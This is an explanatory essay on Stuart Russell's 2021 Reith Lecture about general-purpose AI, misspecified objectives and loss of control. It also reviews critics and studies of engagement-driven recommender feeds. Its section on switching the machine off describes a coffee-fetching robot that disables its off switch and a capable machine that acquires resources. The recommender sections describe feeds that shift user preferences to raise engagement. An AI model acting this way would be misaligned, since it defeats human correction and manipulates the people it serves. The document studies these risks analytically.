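# Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lecture "The Biggest Event in Human History"

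## Background: the BBC series, Stuart Russell and the ideas he brought

"The Biggest Event in Human History" is a radio lecture about artificial intelligence (AI) by Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. It was the first of his four 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, titled "Living with Artificial Intelligence". The BBC recorded it before an audience at the Alan Turing Institute in the British Library in London, and the journalist Anita Anand chaired the event. The lecture and questions run to 58 minutes, according to the BBC's index entry for the programme, *The Biggest Event in Human History*. Radio 4 broadcast them on the morning of 1 December 2021. Russell argued that AI able to do whatever people can do would bring very large benefits, but that machines pursuing a fixed objective could escape human control if the objective is wrong.

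The Reith Lectures are a yearly BBC series in which a prominent figure addresses the general public. They began in 1948 in honour of John Reith, the corporation's first director-general, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave the first, as McCarty recounts in *Russell on "Living with artificial intelligence"* (2021). Scientists had given the lectures before, including the physicist Stephen Hawking in 2016. Stuart Russell was the first computer scientist to do so, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021).

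Russell's second lecture, in Manchester, was about weapons that find and attack people without human supervision. The third, in Edinburgh, was about work and what people might still do better than machines. In the last, in Newcastle, he returned to human control. The BBC's announcement, *Reith Lectures 2021* (2021), said that he would propose a new way of building AI, in which machines know that they do not know what people really want. The first lecture therefore had to explain what AI is and why success might be a problem, and Russell left most of the remedy for the end of the series. Quotations from the first lecture below come from published accounts, not from the BBC's transcript.

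### Russell's road to the lecture

Russell is best known among computer scientists for the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, written with Peter Norvig. The first edition came out in 1995 and the fourth in 2021, and more than 1,500 universities in 135 countries use it, according to *Stuart Russell*, the Bennett School's biographical page at Cambridge. The book presents AI as the design of "rational agents", programs that choose the action expected to best achieve their objective. In the lecture, Russell criticised this approach, which his own textbook had taught to a generation of students.

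The first edition had already raised this doubt in a small way, in a last section titled "What If We Do Succeed?" In *Human Compatible* (2019), his book for general readers, Russell recalls that the section pointed to good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusion. By 2013 he thought this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. Three years later he founded a research group at Berkeley to work on it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) opened with a grant of $5,555,550 over five years from the Open Philanthropy Project, an American funder. It was to focus mainly on "value alignment", which Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, explained as training AI systems to understand what a person really wants, so that they need not rely on their initial programming alone.

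*Human Compatible* set out the whole case two years before the BBC series, and Russell presented it to a radio audience in the lectures. He also had more immediate concerns. He had built a seismic monitoring system for the nuclear-test-ban treaty, and he was campaigning for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

### Objectives, the standard model and general-purpose AI

An *objective* is what people build or train a machine to achieve. Engineers often write it as a number to maximize or minimize. The *standard model* is Russell's name for the usual way of building AI, in which people fix the objective and the machine finds the means. AI and Faith, a group that discusses technology and religion, quotes his plain version, "We feed objectives into them, and off they go."

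A route planner stores a map as a network of road stretches, each with an expected travel time. The driver enters a destination, and the program searches the possible routes for the one with the smallest total, T = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ, where each t is the time for one stretch. Suppose the quickest route takes 24 minutes and runs down a narrow street past a primary school, while the ring road takes 25. A planner whose only objective is to minimise time will always choose the school street, because T does not account for children, noise or the driver's nerves. Its designers can add a penalty for such streets, but they have to think of doing so and then decide how many minutes the penalty should be.

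*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), an essay published a few months after the lectures, lists route-finding among the successes of the standard model. The model also covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The program looks for the behaviour that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number usually a little below one, makes later rewards count for less. People choose the rewards from which the program works out its behaviour. Russell's complaint extends well beyond one kind of software. He points out that control engineers, statisticians and economists proceed in much the same way, minimising a cost function or maximising a utility that somebody has written down beforehand.

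The lecture derived the standard model from a definition of human intelligence. Russell said that humans are intelligent "to the extent that our actions can be expected to achieve ...", as transcribed by Willard McCarty, a humanities scholar at King's College London, and that AI researchers then applied the same test to machines. Russell called this a widely accepted definition from the 1950s and supported it with Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and not about ends. McCarty objected on the day of the broadcast that Russell had given no source for the definition, that it left out many kinds of intelligence that people treasure, and that Aristotle had been writing only about practical wisdom. McCarty suspected that the definition of machine intelligence had instead been applied to humans.

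The 2022 essay offers a partial answer. It traces the idea of rational action from Aristotle, through Antoine Arnauld, who in the seventeenth century recommended choosing the action with the best probability-weighted average outcome, to the twentieth-century utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The idea is clearly older than computers, but these are all theories of how to choose well, and equating intelligence with choosing well is a further step. McCarty's point about that step seems fair. It does little to weaken Russell's warning, though, which depends only on the claim that engineers build machines on this pattern.

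*General-purpose AI* is Russell's term for a system that can quickly learn to do well at the full range of tasks humans can do. *How dangerous is AI?* (Prospect, 2021), a review by a writer who attended the recording, quotes him as saying that this "has been the goal of AI since the beginning" and reports his admission that the goal was a long way off. In the essay, he extends the definition to tasks that "collections of humans" can do, which would include the work of a company or a government department. The arrival of such a system is the event in the lecture's title. *Getting AI Right* (Manyika, 2022) quotes the opening of the lectures, where Russell called "the eventual emergence of general-purpose artificial intelligence" the biggest event in human history.

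He does not picture this as a machine passing a human mark on a single scale of intelligence. In the essay, he gives the examples of a search engine, which remembers very well but cannot plan at all, and a chess program, which plans very well but cannot remember. He expects that by the time one system is competent at every kind of task, it will be far better than people at many of them, because computers are faster and can take in and store much more.

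### The warnings Russell inherited

In the essay Russell traces the fear of losing control to Alan Turing, the mathematician many regard as the founder of computer science. Turing thought that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should therefore "expect the machines to take control". He made this prediction on BBC radio about seventy years before Russell's lecture, in a talk of about 1951 called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. The talk was part of *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme produced at the BBC's Manchester studios. Prospect's review wrongly links the line to Turing's 1950 paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence".

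Turing based his prediction that machines would take control on their abilities. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel in which people ban machines for fear of being replaced, but his tone was light enough that scholars still disagree about how serious he was. In another BBC talk of 1951, he considered switching off the power "at strategic moments" and thought that even then people would feel greatly humbled. His prediction does not mention a badly chosen objective, so Russell reads him generously when he writes that he believes Turing had in mind machines with fixed objectives at odds with human benefit.

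Norbert Wiener was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) started from a program that played checkers (draughts) and, after ten to twenty hours of practice, could beat the person who had programmed it. He concluded that a learning machine can arrive at strategies its makers did not foresee and act on them faster than they can follow. People might understand what had gone wrong only when it was too late, so he warned that they had better make sure beforehand that they had given the machine "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation".

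In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory run for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner by making bottles he can't sell before he learns he should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a machine that learns strategy from a war game may win on points but lose the country, if the rules for winning don't match what the country wants. Wiener also used folk tales and horror stories, as Russell later used the story of King Midas. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

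Wiener's warning applies only to a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it". The route planner is not such a machine, because the driver can see the school and take another road. People can also correct much ordinary software when it does something they don't want. A wrong objective leads to catastrophe only if correction fails or comes too late, so anyone who adopts Wiener's argument has to explain why that would happen.

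In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, offered speed as one reason. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could then design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", in a passage that Gizmodo reprints. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, dates an earlier version of the idea to 1959.

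Prospect's review ends its quotation at the word "make", but Good's sentence continues with the proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The proviso makes the famous line much less cheerful. Good's argument also assumes that each improvement does not make the next one much harder to find, which does not follow from the definition. If improvements do become much harder to find, machine intelligence could rise slowly rather than explosively, and people would have more time to notice mistakes.

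The lecture takes its title from an article by four scientists that *The Independent* published on 1 May 2014, when the film *Transcendence*, about a scientist whose mind becomes a computer program, was in cinemas. In *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) urged readers not to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They wrote that success in creating AI "would be the biggest event in human history", and that it might also be the last "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". The BBC's announcement credited the phrase "biggest event" to Hawking alone, although Russell co-wrote the article.

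Hawking and the others argued in the article that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, and the long-term effects on whether anyone can control it at all. Russell kept this distinction in the Reith series and gave a lecture each to weapons and jobs, both short-term concerns. The article also argued that if an alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, humanity would hardly reply "OK, call us when you get here", yet that was more or less its attitude to AI. Russell (2019) used the "biggest event" line again five years later in the *New York Times*. He added that the danger lay in machines that look further ahead than humans can while pursuing objectives that humans gave them, not in the film robot that wakes up and decides to hate people.

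### What AI could do in December 2021

Radio 4 broadcast the lecture a year before ChatGPT was released, when most people encountered AI inside other products. It translated between more than a hundred languages, recognised faces and speech, and chose what appeared in search results and social-media feeds. Programs had beaten the best human players at chess, Go and the video game *StarCraft*, and DeepMind's AlphaFold had made major progress on predicting the shapes of proteins, a problem about fifty years old. Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which learn by predicting the next word of a text, could already write fluent prose and some computer code. AI still lacked common sense, reasoning about cause and effect, and reliable behaviour in situations unlike the training data, according to Manyika's survey of the field. Russell found the language models' grasp of language "brittle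 and often parrot-like". He thought it overly optimistic to expect more data and computing power to be enough, and he expected the field to move back within a decade towards systems based on logic and probability. He declined to give a date for general-purpose AI because it depended on breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict, but he noted that the vast majority of AI researchers expected it within the century.

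## The lecture's argument: great benefits, wrong objectives and loss of control

Russell argued in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that if general-purpose AI offered no benefits, nobody would be trying to build it and there would be no danger to discuss. In the lecture he said that such a system "would have access to all the knowledge and skills of the human race", as Prospect quotes him, and he listed jobs it could do, including building bridges, cooking dinner for a hundred guests and teaching a child to read. He also hoped that it could raise everyone on Earth to a "respectable" standard of living, according to the World Socialist Movement's short summary of the series, *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*.

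In his 2022 essay, Russell put a price on this hope. He took "respectable" to mean the 88th percentile in the United States, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. Giving everyone that standard would raise world output from $76 trillion a year to $750 trillion, an extra $674 trillion every year. To find what a permanent yearly income is worth today, economists divide it by a discount rate, the rate at which they mark down money that arrives later. Russell used 5 per cent:

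$674 trillion ÷ 0.05 ≈ $13,500 trillion, or $13.5 quadrillion.

The division assumes that the whole gain arrives at once and lasts for ever. Russell gives $9.4 quadrillion if the gain phases in over ten years and $6.8 quadrillion if it takes twenty. The discount rate matters as much. At 3 per cent an immediate gain is worth about $22.5 quadrillion, and at 10 per cent $6.7 quadrillion. These values also make sense only at today's prices, because Russell expects many services to become almost free. In a 2020 debate with the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, he said that two centuries ago a journey to Australia was something like a billion-dollar expedition with an 80 per cent chance of death, and that people now book it on a phone. He thought that training a neurosurgeon or building a railway to a remote village could become cheap and easy in the same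 way.

The arithmetic values the goal correctly but doesn't show that AI can reach it. The last tenfold rise in output per person took from 1820 to 2010 and needed railways, electricity and computers, among other inventions. Russell supposes that the next one needs no further revolutionary inventions, because machines that can do any job could apply existing knowledge without large numbers of specialists and contractors. He concedes that companies or countries might hoard the technology, and that land and perhaps raw materials would become relatively more expensive. These are large concessions, because the calculation covers everyone on Earth. But Russell's argument that investors will keep going holds even if the estimate is far too high, since a hundredth of the total would be $135 trillion.

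### Rutherford, Szilard and the question of timing

The Herald reported that Russell admitted general-purpose AI was a long way off, then told a story to show why this should not reassure anyone. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist and refugee, read the remark in *The Times* the next morning. He went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron that strikes one atom releases more neutrons to strike others. In Russell's telling, the problem went "from impossible to essentially solved in less than 24 hours". Russell had already used the story in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016).

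"Essentially solved" overstates Szilard's progress, because he did not know of an element in which the reaction would work. Physicists discovered fission only at the end of 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942. Nine years from "moonshine" to a working reactor is still quick, but one well-chosen case cannot show how often confident experts are wrong. Russell needs only a weaker claim, that people should not put off preparing just because experts think something is distant. In the 2019 article, he imagined astronomers finding an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. People would not wait until 2068 to start work, because they could not know in advance how long it would take.

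### What people leave out of an objective

The rules of Go define winning completely, but Russell said in the lecture that once AI leaves the laboratory, people can no longer state their objectives "completely and correctly". He gave the self-driving car as an example. Its designers have to balance speed against passenger safety, and also consider legality, comfort, politeness and the safety of sheep. A car that gave safety absolute priority would never leave the garage, so somebody has to decide how much risk to accept to save a minute. Objectives are even harder to state in medicine. Russell points out in his essay that a system recommending treatments would have to serve patients, families, doctors, insurers and taxpayers, whose preferences differ from case to case.

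A longer list of objectives could still leave out things that a machine with new abilities can damage. Russell argued in the Future of Life Institute debate that people list only the things they already argue about, such as whether to spend money on schools or hospitals. Nobody lists the colour of the sky, because nobody can change it, yet plenty of people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

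A misspecified objective can be ordinary. Iyad Rahwan, who studies machine behaviour in Berlin, gave Prospect the example of a system told to sell more IVF treatment. It might learn to encourage people to delay having children, so that more of them would need IVF later. Rahwan said that only a very villainous person would think of that, and that the system's builders might never know it was doing this.

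Russell illustrated the problem with two old stories, which Tomorrow's Company's *Guilty* (2021) retells. King Midas asked the gods to turn everything he touched to gold, and then found that he could not eat or drink. The sorcerer's apprentice told enchanted brooms to fetch water, set no limit, and nearly drowned. The second story better matches Russell's larger fear, because only it is about loss of control. Midas left something out of his wish, but in Ovid's version he repents and the god tells him how to wash the gift away. The apprentice sees what is going wrong but cannot stop it. In Goethe's poem he has forgotten the word that stops the broom, and when he chops it in half, both halves fetch water.

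Russell argued that the danger from AI depends on both the objectives people set and the machine's power. His example of harm from simple software was social-media algorithms, which he called not "particularly intelligent" in a passage quoted by the New Statesman. He expected a much more capable machine with a wrong objective to do more damage and to be harder to stop. Tomorrow's Company covered only half of this argument when it concluded that the power of AI is not the issue, only the objectives people set.

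### The Midas story as a theorem

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, both members of Russell's research centre at Berkeley, worked out when a wrong objective must lead to a bad outcome. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so eventually more of one feature means less of another. The person gives a machine an objective that counts only some of the features, and the machine keeps raising its score on that objective as far as the resources allow.

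Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. The proof is that if a missing feature were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to raise a feature in the objective, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

The lowest possible level might be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also asked when the person must end up worse off than any level one cares to name, whatever incomplete objective she chose. They found two conditions:

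- Going too far in any direction has to make the world either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of value u, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be compact (closed and bounded).
- A missing feature has to be able to fall far enough.

The first condition holds, for instance, when the extra benefit each feature brings for the resources it uses keeps shrinking towards zero. Benefits and resource use must also add up across features, and each extra unit of any feature must use at least some fixed minimum of resources.

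The following example illustrates the theorem but is not a strict case of it, because it uses logarithms, which are undefined at zero and below. Midas has 10 units to split between gold, g, and food, f. He values ln g + ln f, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before, but the machine's objective includes only gold.

| Gold (the machine's score) | Food | True value to Midas |
|---|---|---|
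| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Midas becomes better off as the machine makes gold, up to 5 units, and someone testing it at that stage would be pleased with it. At 9 units he is back where he started, and after that the value falls without limit as the food runs out. The machine's score keeps rising throughout, so the score alone doesn't show that more gold makes Midas worse off after 5 units. The row for 8 units shows why the second condition matters. If something guaranteed Midas two units of food, the machine would have to stop there, and he would still be better off than at the beginning.

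Midas could also stop the machine at 5. The theorem assumes that nobody revises the objective, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can change the outcome. A person who keeps updating the objective to cover what currently matters most to her can keep gaining, up to a point, if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for her to react. She must also remain able to change the objective. Another fix is to make the machine leave every unlisted feature as it found it, which is hard when nobody knows what all the features are. So the mathematics supports Russell on wrong objectives, but only for cases where correction fails. He needs a separate argument that correction fails, as Wiener did in 1960.

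### Why switching the machine off might fail

In Scientific American, Russell illustrated his argument about correction with a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. Suppose it scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Leaving the switch alone gives an expected score of 0.9, while disabling it gives 1 if doing so carries no penalty. A program that picks the higher expected score will disable the switch, even without any fear of death. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell also expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to acquire physical and computing resources, because they are useful for nearly any objective.

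Consciousness plays no part in this, and the lecture treated it as an irrelevance, according to the World Socialist Movement.

The coffee sum gives the robot a reason to disable the switch but not the ability. An ordinary coffee robot has no information about the switch. Russell says people could no more "just switch off" a superintelligent machine than beat AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, by putting stones on the right squares. That comparison assumes that superhuman planning will carry over from a board to the world, and Russell knows this is a big step. In the Future of Life Institute debate, he pointed out that a Go player sees the whole board, knows all the rules and has a couple of hundred legal moves, whereas a person has about 600 muscles, which can each act perhaps ten times a second, and makes plans that last for years. He thought researchers would relax these restrictions one by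 one. That may well be right, but it is a forecast about research and does not follow from the coffee sum.

### Pinker's objection: nobody would be so stupid

Pinker had attacked stories of this kind in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. One of his targets came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was in Russell's audience in London. In Bostrom's scenario, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible takes apart everything on Earth for material, including people. Pinker called such scenarios "self-refuting". He argued that they depend on designers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it, and on a machine that can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple request. In his view, intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals and working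 out what a speaker means.

On the second point Russell has a good answer, which he gave in 2019 to a similar objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. A machine may know exactly what trouble it is causing, but if its objective does not count that trouble, it is, Russell wrote, "none of its concern". Understanding what people want does not by itself make a machine act on it, just as making a self-driving car a better driver does not make it start refusing addresses divisible by 17. Engineers could presumably build a machine that does act on what people want, though, and Russell recommends roughly this, so the two men disagree less here than they seem to.

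Pinker also said in the Future of Life Institute debate that no sensible artifact has a single goal. A car has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. Russell replied that any number of goals still produces one ranking of possible futures, and what matters is whether people would rank them the same way. He invited Pinker to write out the correct objective, but Pinker did not. Russell admitted that adding more goals reduces the risk. How much risk would remain after a long and careful list of goals is an empirical question, and neither had evidence on it.

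Russell and Pinker disagreed most sharply about testing. Russell gave the example of Intel's Pentium chip, which still had an arithmetic bug after billions of test calculations. (He recalled the bug as being in multiplication, but the famous 1994 bug was in division.) To test a machine that acts in the world, engineers would need to simulate the world and every way the machine could use it. Pinker answered that the same complexity would hinder the machine, which also could not foresee how people would react and would have to learn about the physical world through time-consuming experiments. This objection is stronger than his original one. It makes the all-knowing machine of the thought experiments look unlikely, but a far less capable machine could still be too hard for the people in charge to control.

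Pinker never shows that testing a machine with little power would reveal what it would do with a lot, and Russell never shows that anyone will give a machine that much power or that it could take it. In the same debate, Russell said he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either restrict the technology or make it safe. Two years later, in the essay, he wrote that the standard model made machines taking control "almost inevitable". The two statements are consistent only if he expected people to give up the standard model in time. He compared himself to a nuclear engineer pointing out how a reactor design could fail, and that is probably the fairest way to read the lecture too.

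### Ball's objection: intelligence may not come apart from feeling

Philip Ball, a science writer who reviewed the lecture for Prospect, did not think Pinker was necessarily right, but he thought the objection raised a deeper question about what intelligence is. Russell's machine can do everything people can do but has no feeling for them. Ball doubted that designers can add and remove mental abilities like modules, since no known mind works that way. He thought a machine with every human ability might have to copy the whole human mind, including empathy and perhaps consciousness, and that cold reasoning alone might be less versatile. He also asked why anyone would want all these abilities in one machine. The answer lies in Russell's economic case, which depends on one kind of system being able to do any job.

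Russell had already argued against the more general idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would develop the right goals by itself. His article cites Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He noted that reinforcement learning works this way, because the algorithms accept whatever reward people give them. But the thesis is about which minds are possible, so it does not settle Ball's question of whether the machines people can actually build will have broad ability without feeling. Ball's only evidence that they won't is that the only examples so far are animals. Even if he is right, that is not much comfort, because people have empathy and have still driven other species to extinction.

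### The remedy in the fourth lecture

In the last lecture Russell proposed giving up the fixed objective. Prospect lists his three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. This uncertainty can give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a robot calculates that a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. The expected value is −2 if it goes ahead regardless and 0 if it does nothing. If it lets her switch it off whenever the plan is bad, the expected value is 6, so it does better by keeping the switch working. This depends on her knowing what she wants and acting on it. People often don't, and Russell notes that a machine that assumed every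 chess player was perfectly rational might conclude that the loser had wanted to lose. He also leaves open how a machine should choose between people who want different things, and how to prevent it from changing what people want so that they are easier to satisfy.

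## The social-media example and what studies have found

Russell's main example of a bad objective already in use was the *recommender system*, software that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees. He said these programs have "more power over people's cognitive intake than any dictator in human history", as the New Statesman quotes him. Their designers had expected algorithms built to maximise clicks to show people more of what they already liked. In Russell's account, the algorithms instead learned "to modify the state of [their] environment – in this case the user's mind". A predictable person is easier to supply with things to click on, and "users with more extreme preferences seemed to be more predictable". The algorithms "don't even know that humans exist or have minds", he added, as quoted in Computing's article *Social media*. In *Human Compatible* he had gone further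 and listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

This account combines four claims, and evidence for one of them may say nothing about the others:

- Platforms build their feeds to maximise *engagement*, meaning measured activity such as clicks, viewing time, likes and replies.
- Ranking posts by engagement favours divisive content.
- Such a feed changes what its users want or believe. This is a *preference shift*.
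- The software learned to change users as a strategy, because changed users would click more later.

Russell's larger argument relies on the claim that a program discovered, without anyone intending it, that it could raise its score by changing people. Such a program would be a small working example of the machine he was warning about. A feed that fills up with infuriating posts because people react to them is a more familiar result of giving a machine a poor objective under the standard model.

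### How far ahead the software looks

Changing people takes time, so a system benefits from it only if it counts later clicks. In an example with invented numbers, a feed can show a user what she already likes and get 0.30 clicks a step, or push her towards a new taste and get 0.20 clicks a step for the first ten steps and 0.60 a step afterwards. Over 10 steps, catering to her gets 3 clicks and pushing her gets 2. Over 100 steps, catering gets 30 and pushing gets 10 × 0.20 + 90 × 0.60 = 56.

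Pushing overtakes catering at the 14th step, so a program that maximises only the next click will never choose pushing. For a reinforcement learner that runs indefinitely, pushing is the better policy when γ, which sets how much later rewards count, is above about 0.87.

A long horizon gives the program an incentive to change people, but it still has to discover how. It must try the ten poor steps often enough to see what follows, and then connect a click at step 50 with a post at step 5. In April 2021 a reader of *Human Compatible* asked for evidence that this was happening. The reader accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do it, but suspected that with the algorithms of the day any gain from changing people would be too small to distinguish from noise, or negligible compared with the easier gain from showing them things they already wanted to click on. One concrete answer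 was that Facebook had experimented with reinforcement learning for its notifications. That suggests the system did some planning ahead, though it doesn't show that anybody's preferences changed.

Public descriptions of the main feeds mostly suggest that they optimise for short-term responses. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that platforms care about long-term goals, such as keeping users happy and bringing them back, but have no good way to measure how showing a particular post affects those goals, so they rank posts by the predicted immediate response. Facebook used a weighted mix of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, when it switched to expected viewing time because ranking by clicks rewarded misleading thumbnails. The claim that platforms optimise for engagement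 is therefore about as well supported as any in this debate, although "clicks" was already an outdated description of what they optimised for in 2021.

The same essay gives a reason to doubt that feeds have made people very predictable. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1 per cent of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5 per cent.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) described recommenders as traditionally short-sighted but called long-term optimisation a growing trend, pointing to reinforcement-learning work at YouTube and Meta. Product testing could have a similar effect more slowly. Companies try rival versions of a feed on different groups of users and keep the ones that bring people back, so they could end up favouring versions that change users, even if each version optimises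 only for the next click. It is unknown whether this has happened. The paper, which Russell co-wrote, is much more cautious than the lecture and says nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

### A simulation in which manipulation pays

Carroll and colleagues built a simulated feed to compare the two kinds of training. Each simulated user's taste is a direction on a circle, and a post gets more engagement the closer its direction is to the user's. Users' tastes start near 130°. Users choose posts partly at random, but less randomly when their tastes lie in certain regions, especially around 270°. Their tastes also drift towards whatever they expect the feed to supply. A feed can therefore get more engagement by moving people to the region where they choose most consistently, which is a simple version of the mechanism Russell describes.

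The researchers scored the posts that users chose in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with a feed of random posts.

| Training | Current tastes (engagement) | Original tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

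Long-horizon training produced the most engagement, but with posts that the same users would have found worthless at the start. The penalty largely fixed this. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30 per cent, which might matter to a company that depends on advertising.

The short-sighted feed moved tastes in the same direction, but less. A preference shift in real users is therefore not by itself evidence of a strategy, since a feed can change people by accident.

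The simulation shows that Russell's story is coherent, but it can't show that the story is true of Facebook or YouTube, because the researchers acknowledge that they deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. The university's own publicity did not make this distinction. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, announced that the study, which used only simulated users, had revealed that "certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences".

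### Experiments on real feeds

In the first very large experiments, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to alter consenting users' feeds for three months during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. People spent substantially less time on both platforms, as one would expect if the usual ranking promotes engagement. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. There was no measurable change in their political attitudes or their *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

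Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the echo-chamber idea on 23,377 Facebook users. They cut the share of posts from politically like-minded sources to 36 per cent for the treated group, compared with 54 per cent in the control group. None of the eight attitudes they had chosen in advance changed measurably, and they could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. A rise of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

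These results do not show that the algorithms are harmless, although some readers took them that way. Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed during the experiment with chronological feeds, so the comparison group was not using the ordinary algorithm. The participants had also used algorithmic feeds before the experiment, and if those feeds have lasting effects on people, removing them for three months would not necessarily reverse those effects.

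The next study, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), examined what engagement ranking selects. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets from each of 806 Twitter users, the first ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown them and the ten newest from accounts they followed. The users rated the tweets with the two sets mixed together. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations, or SD) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17 SD). Readers wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 SD.

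This strongly supports the claim that engagement ranking favoured divisive content, at least on Twitter in 2023. It also shows a gap between what people react to and what they say they want, which is the kind of thing a misspecified objective leaves out. But Milli and colleagues measured reactions to single tweets at one moment, and they warn that the changes in feeling may not last. Ranking by what users say they want is not an obvious cure either. When the researchers re-ranked the tweets this way, hostility fell mainly because users saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

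*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) went further by changing users' feeds. The researchers recruited 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which flagged posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. Participants used X as usual for three days. For the next week, the extension moved the flagged posts down in some participants' feeds and added more such posts to others'. On a 0-to-100 thermometer, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise (the first could be as low as 0.15), but chance would be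 unlikely to produce two effects of similar size in opposite directions.

So the content of a feed can change how people feel about their opponents within a week. But the same data complicate the claim about divisive content. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A ranking system might therefore promote hostile posts largely because it promotes political ones, about a third of which were hostile in these feeds.

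Piccardi and colleagues tested a feed of their own design, while Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the one X actually ran. In the summer of 2023, the latter team randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved views on policy and current news 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For instance, they became more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Among people who already had the algorithm on, switching it off had no detectable effect on their views. Neither change affected partisanship or affective polarisation.

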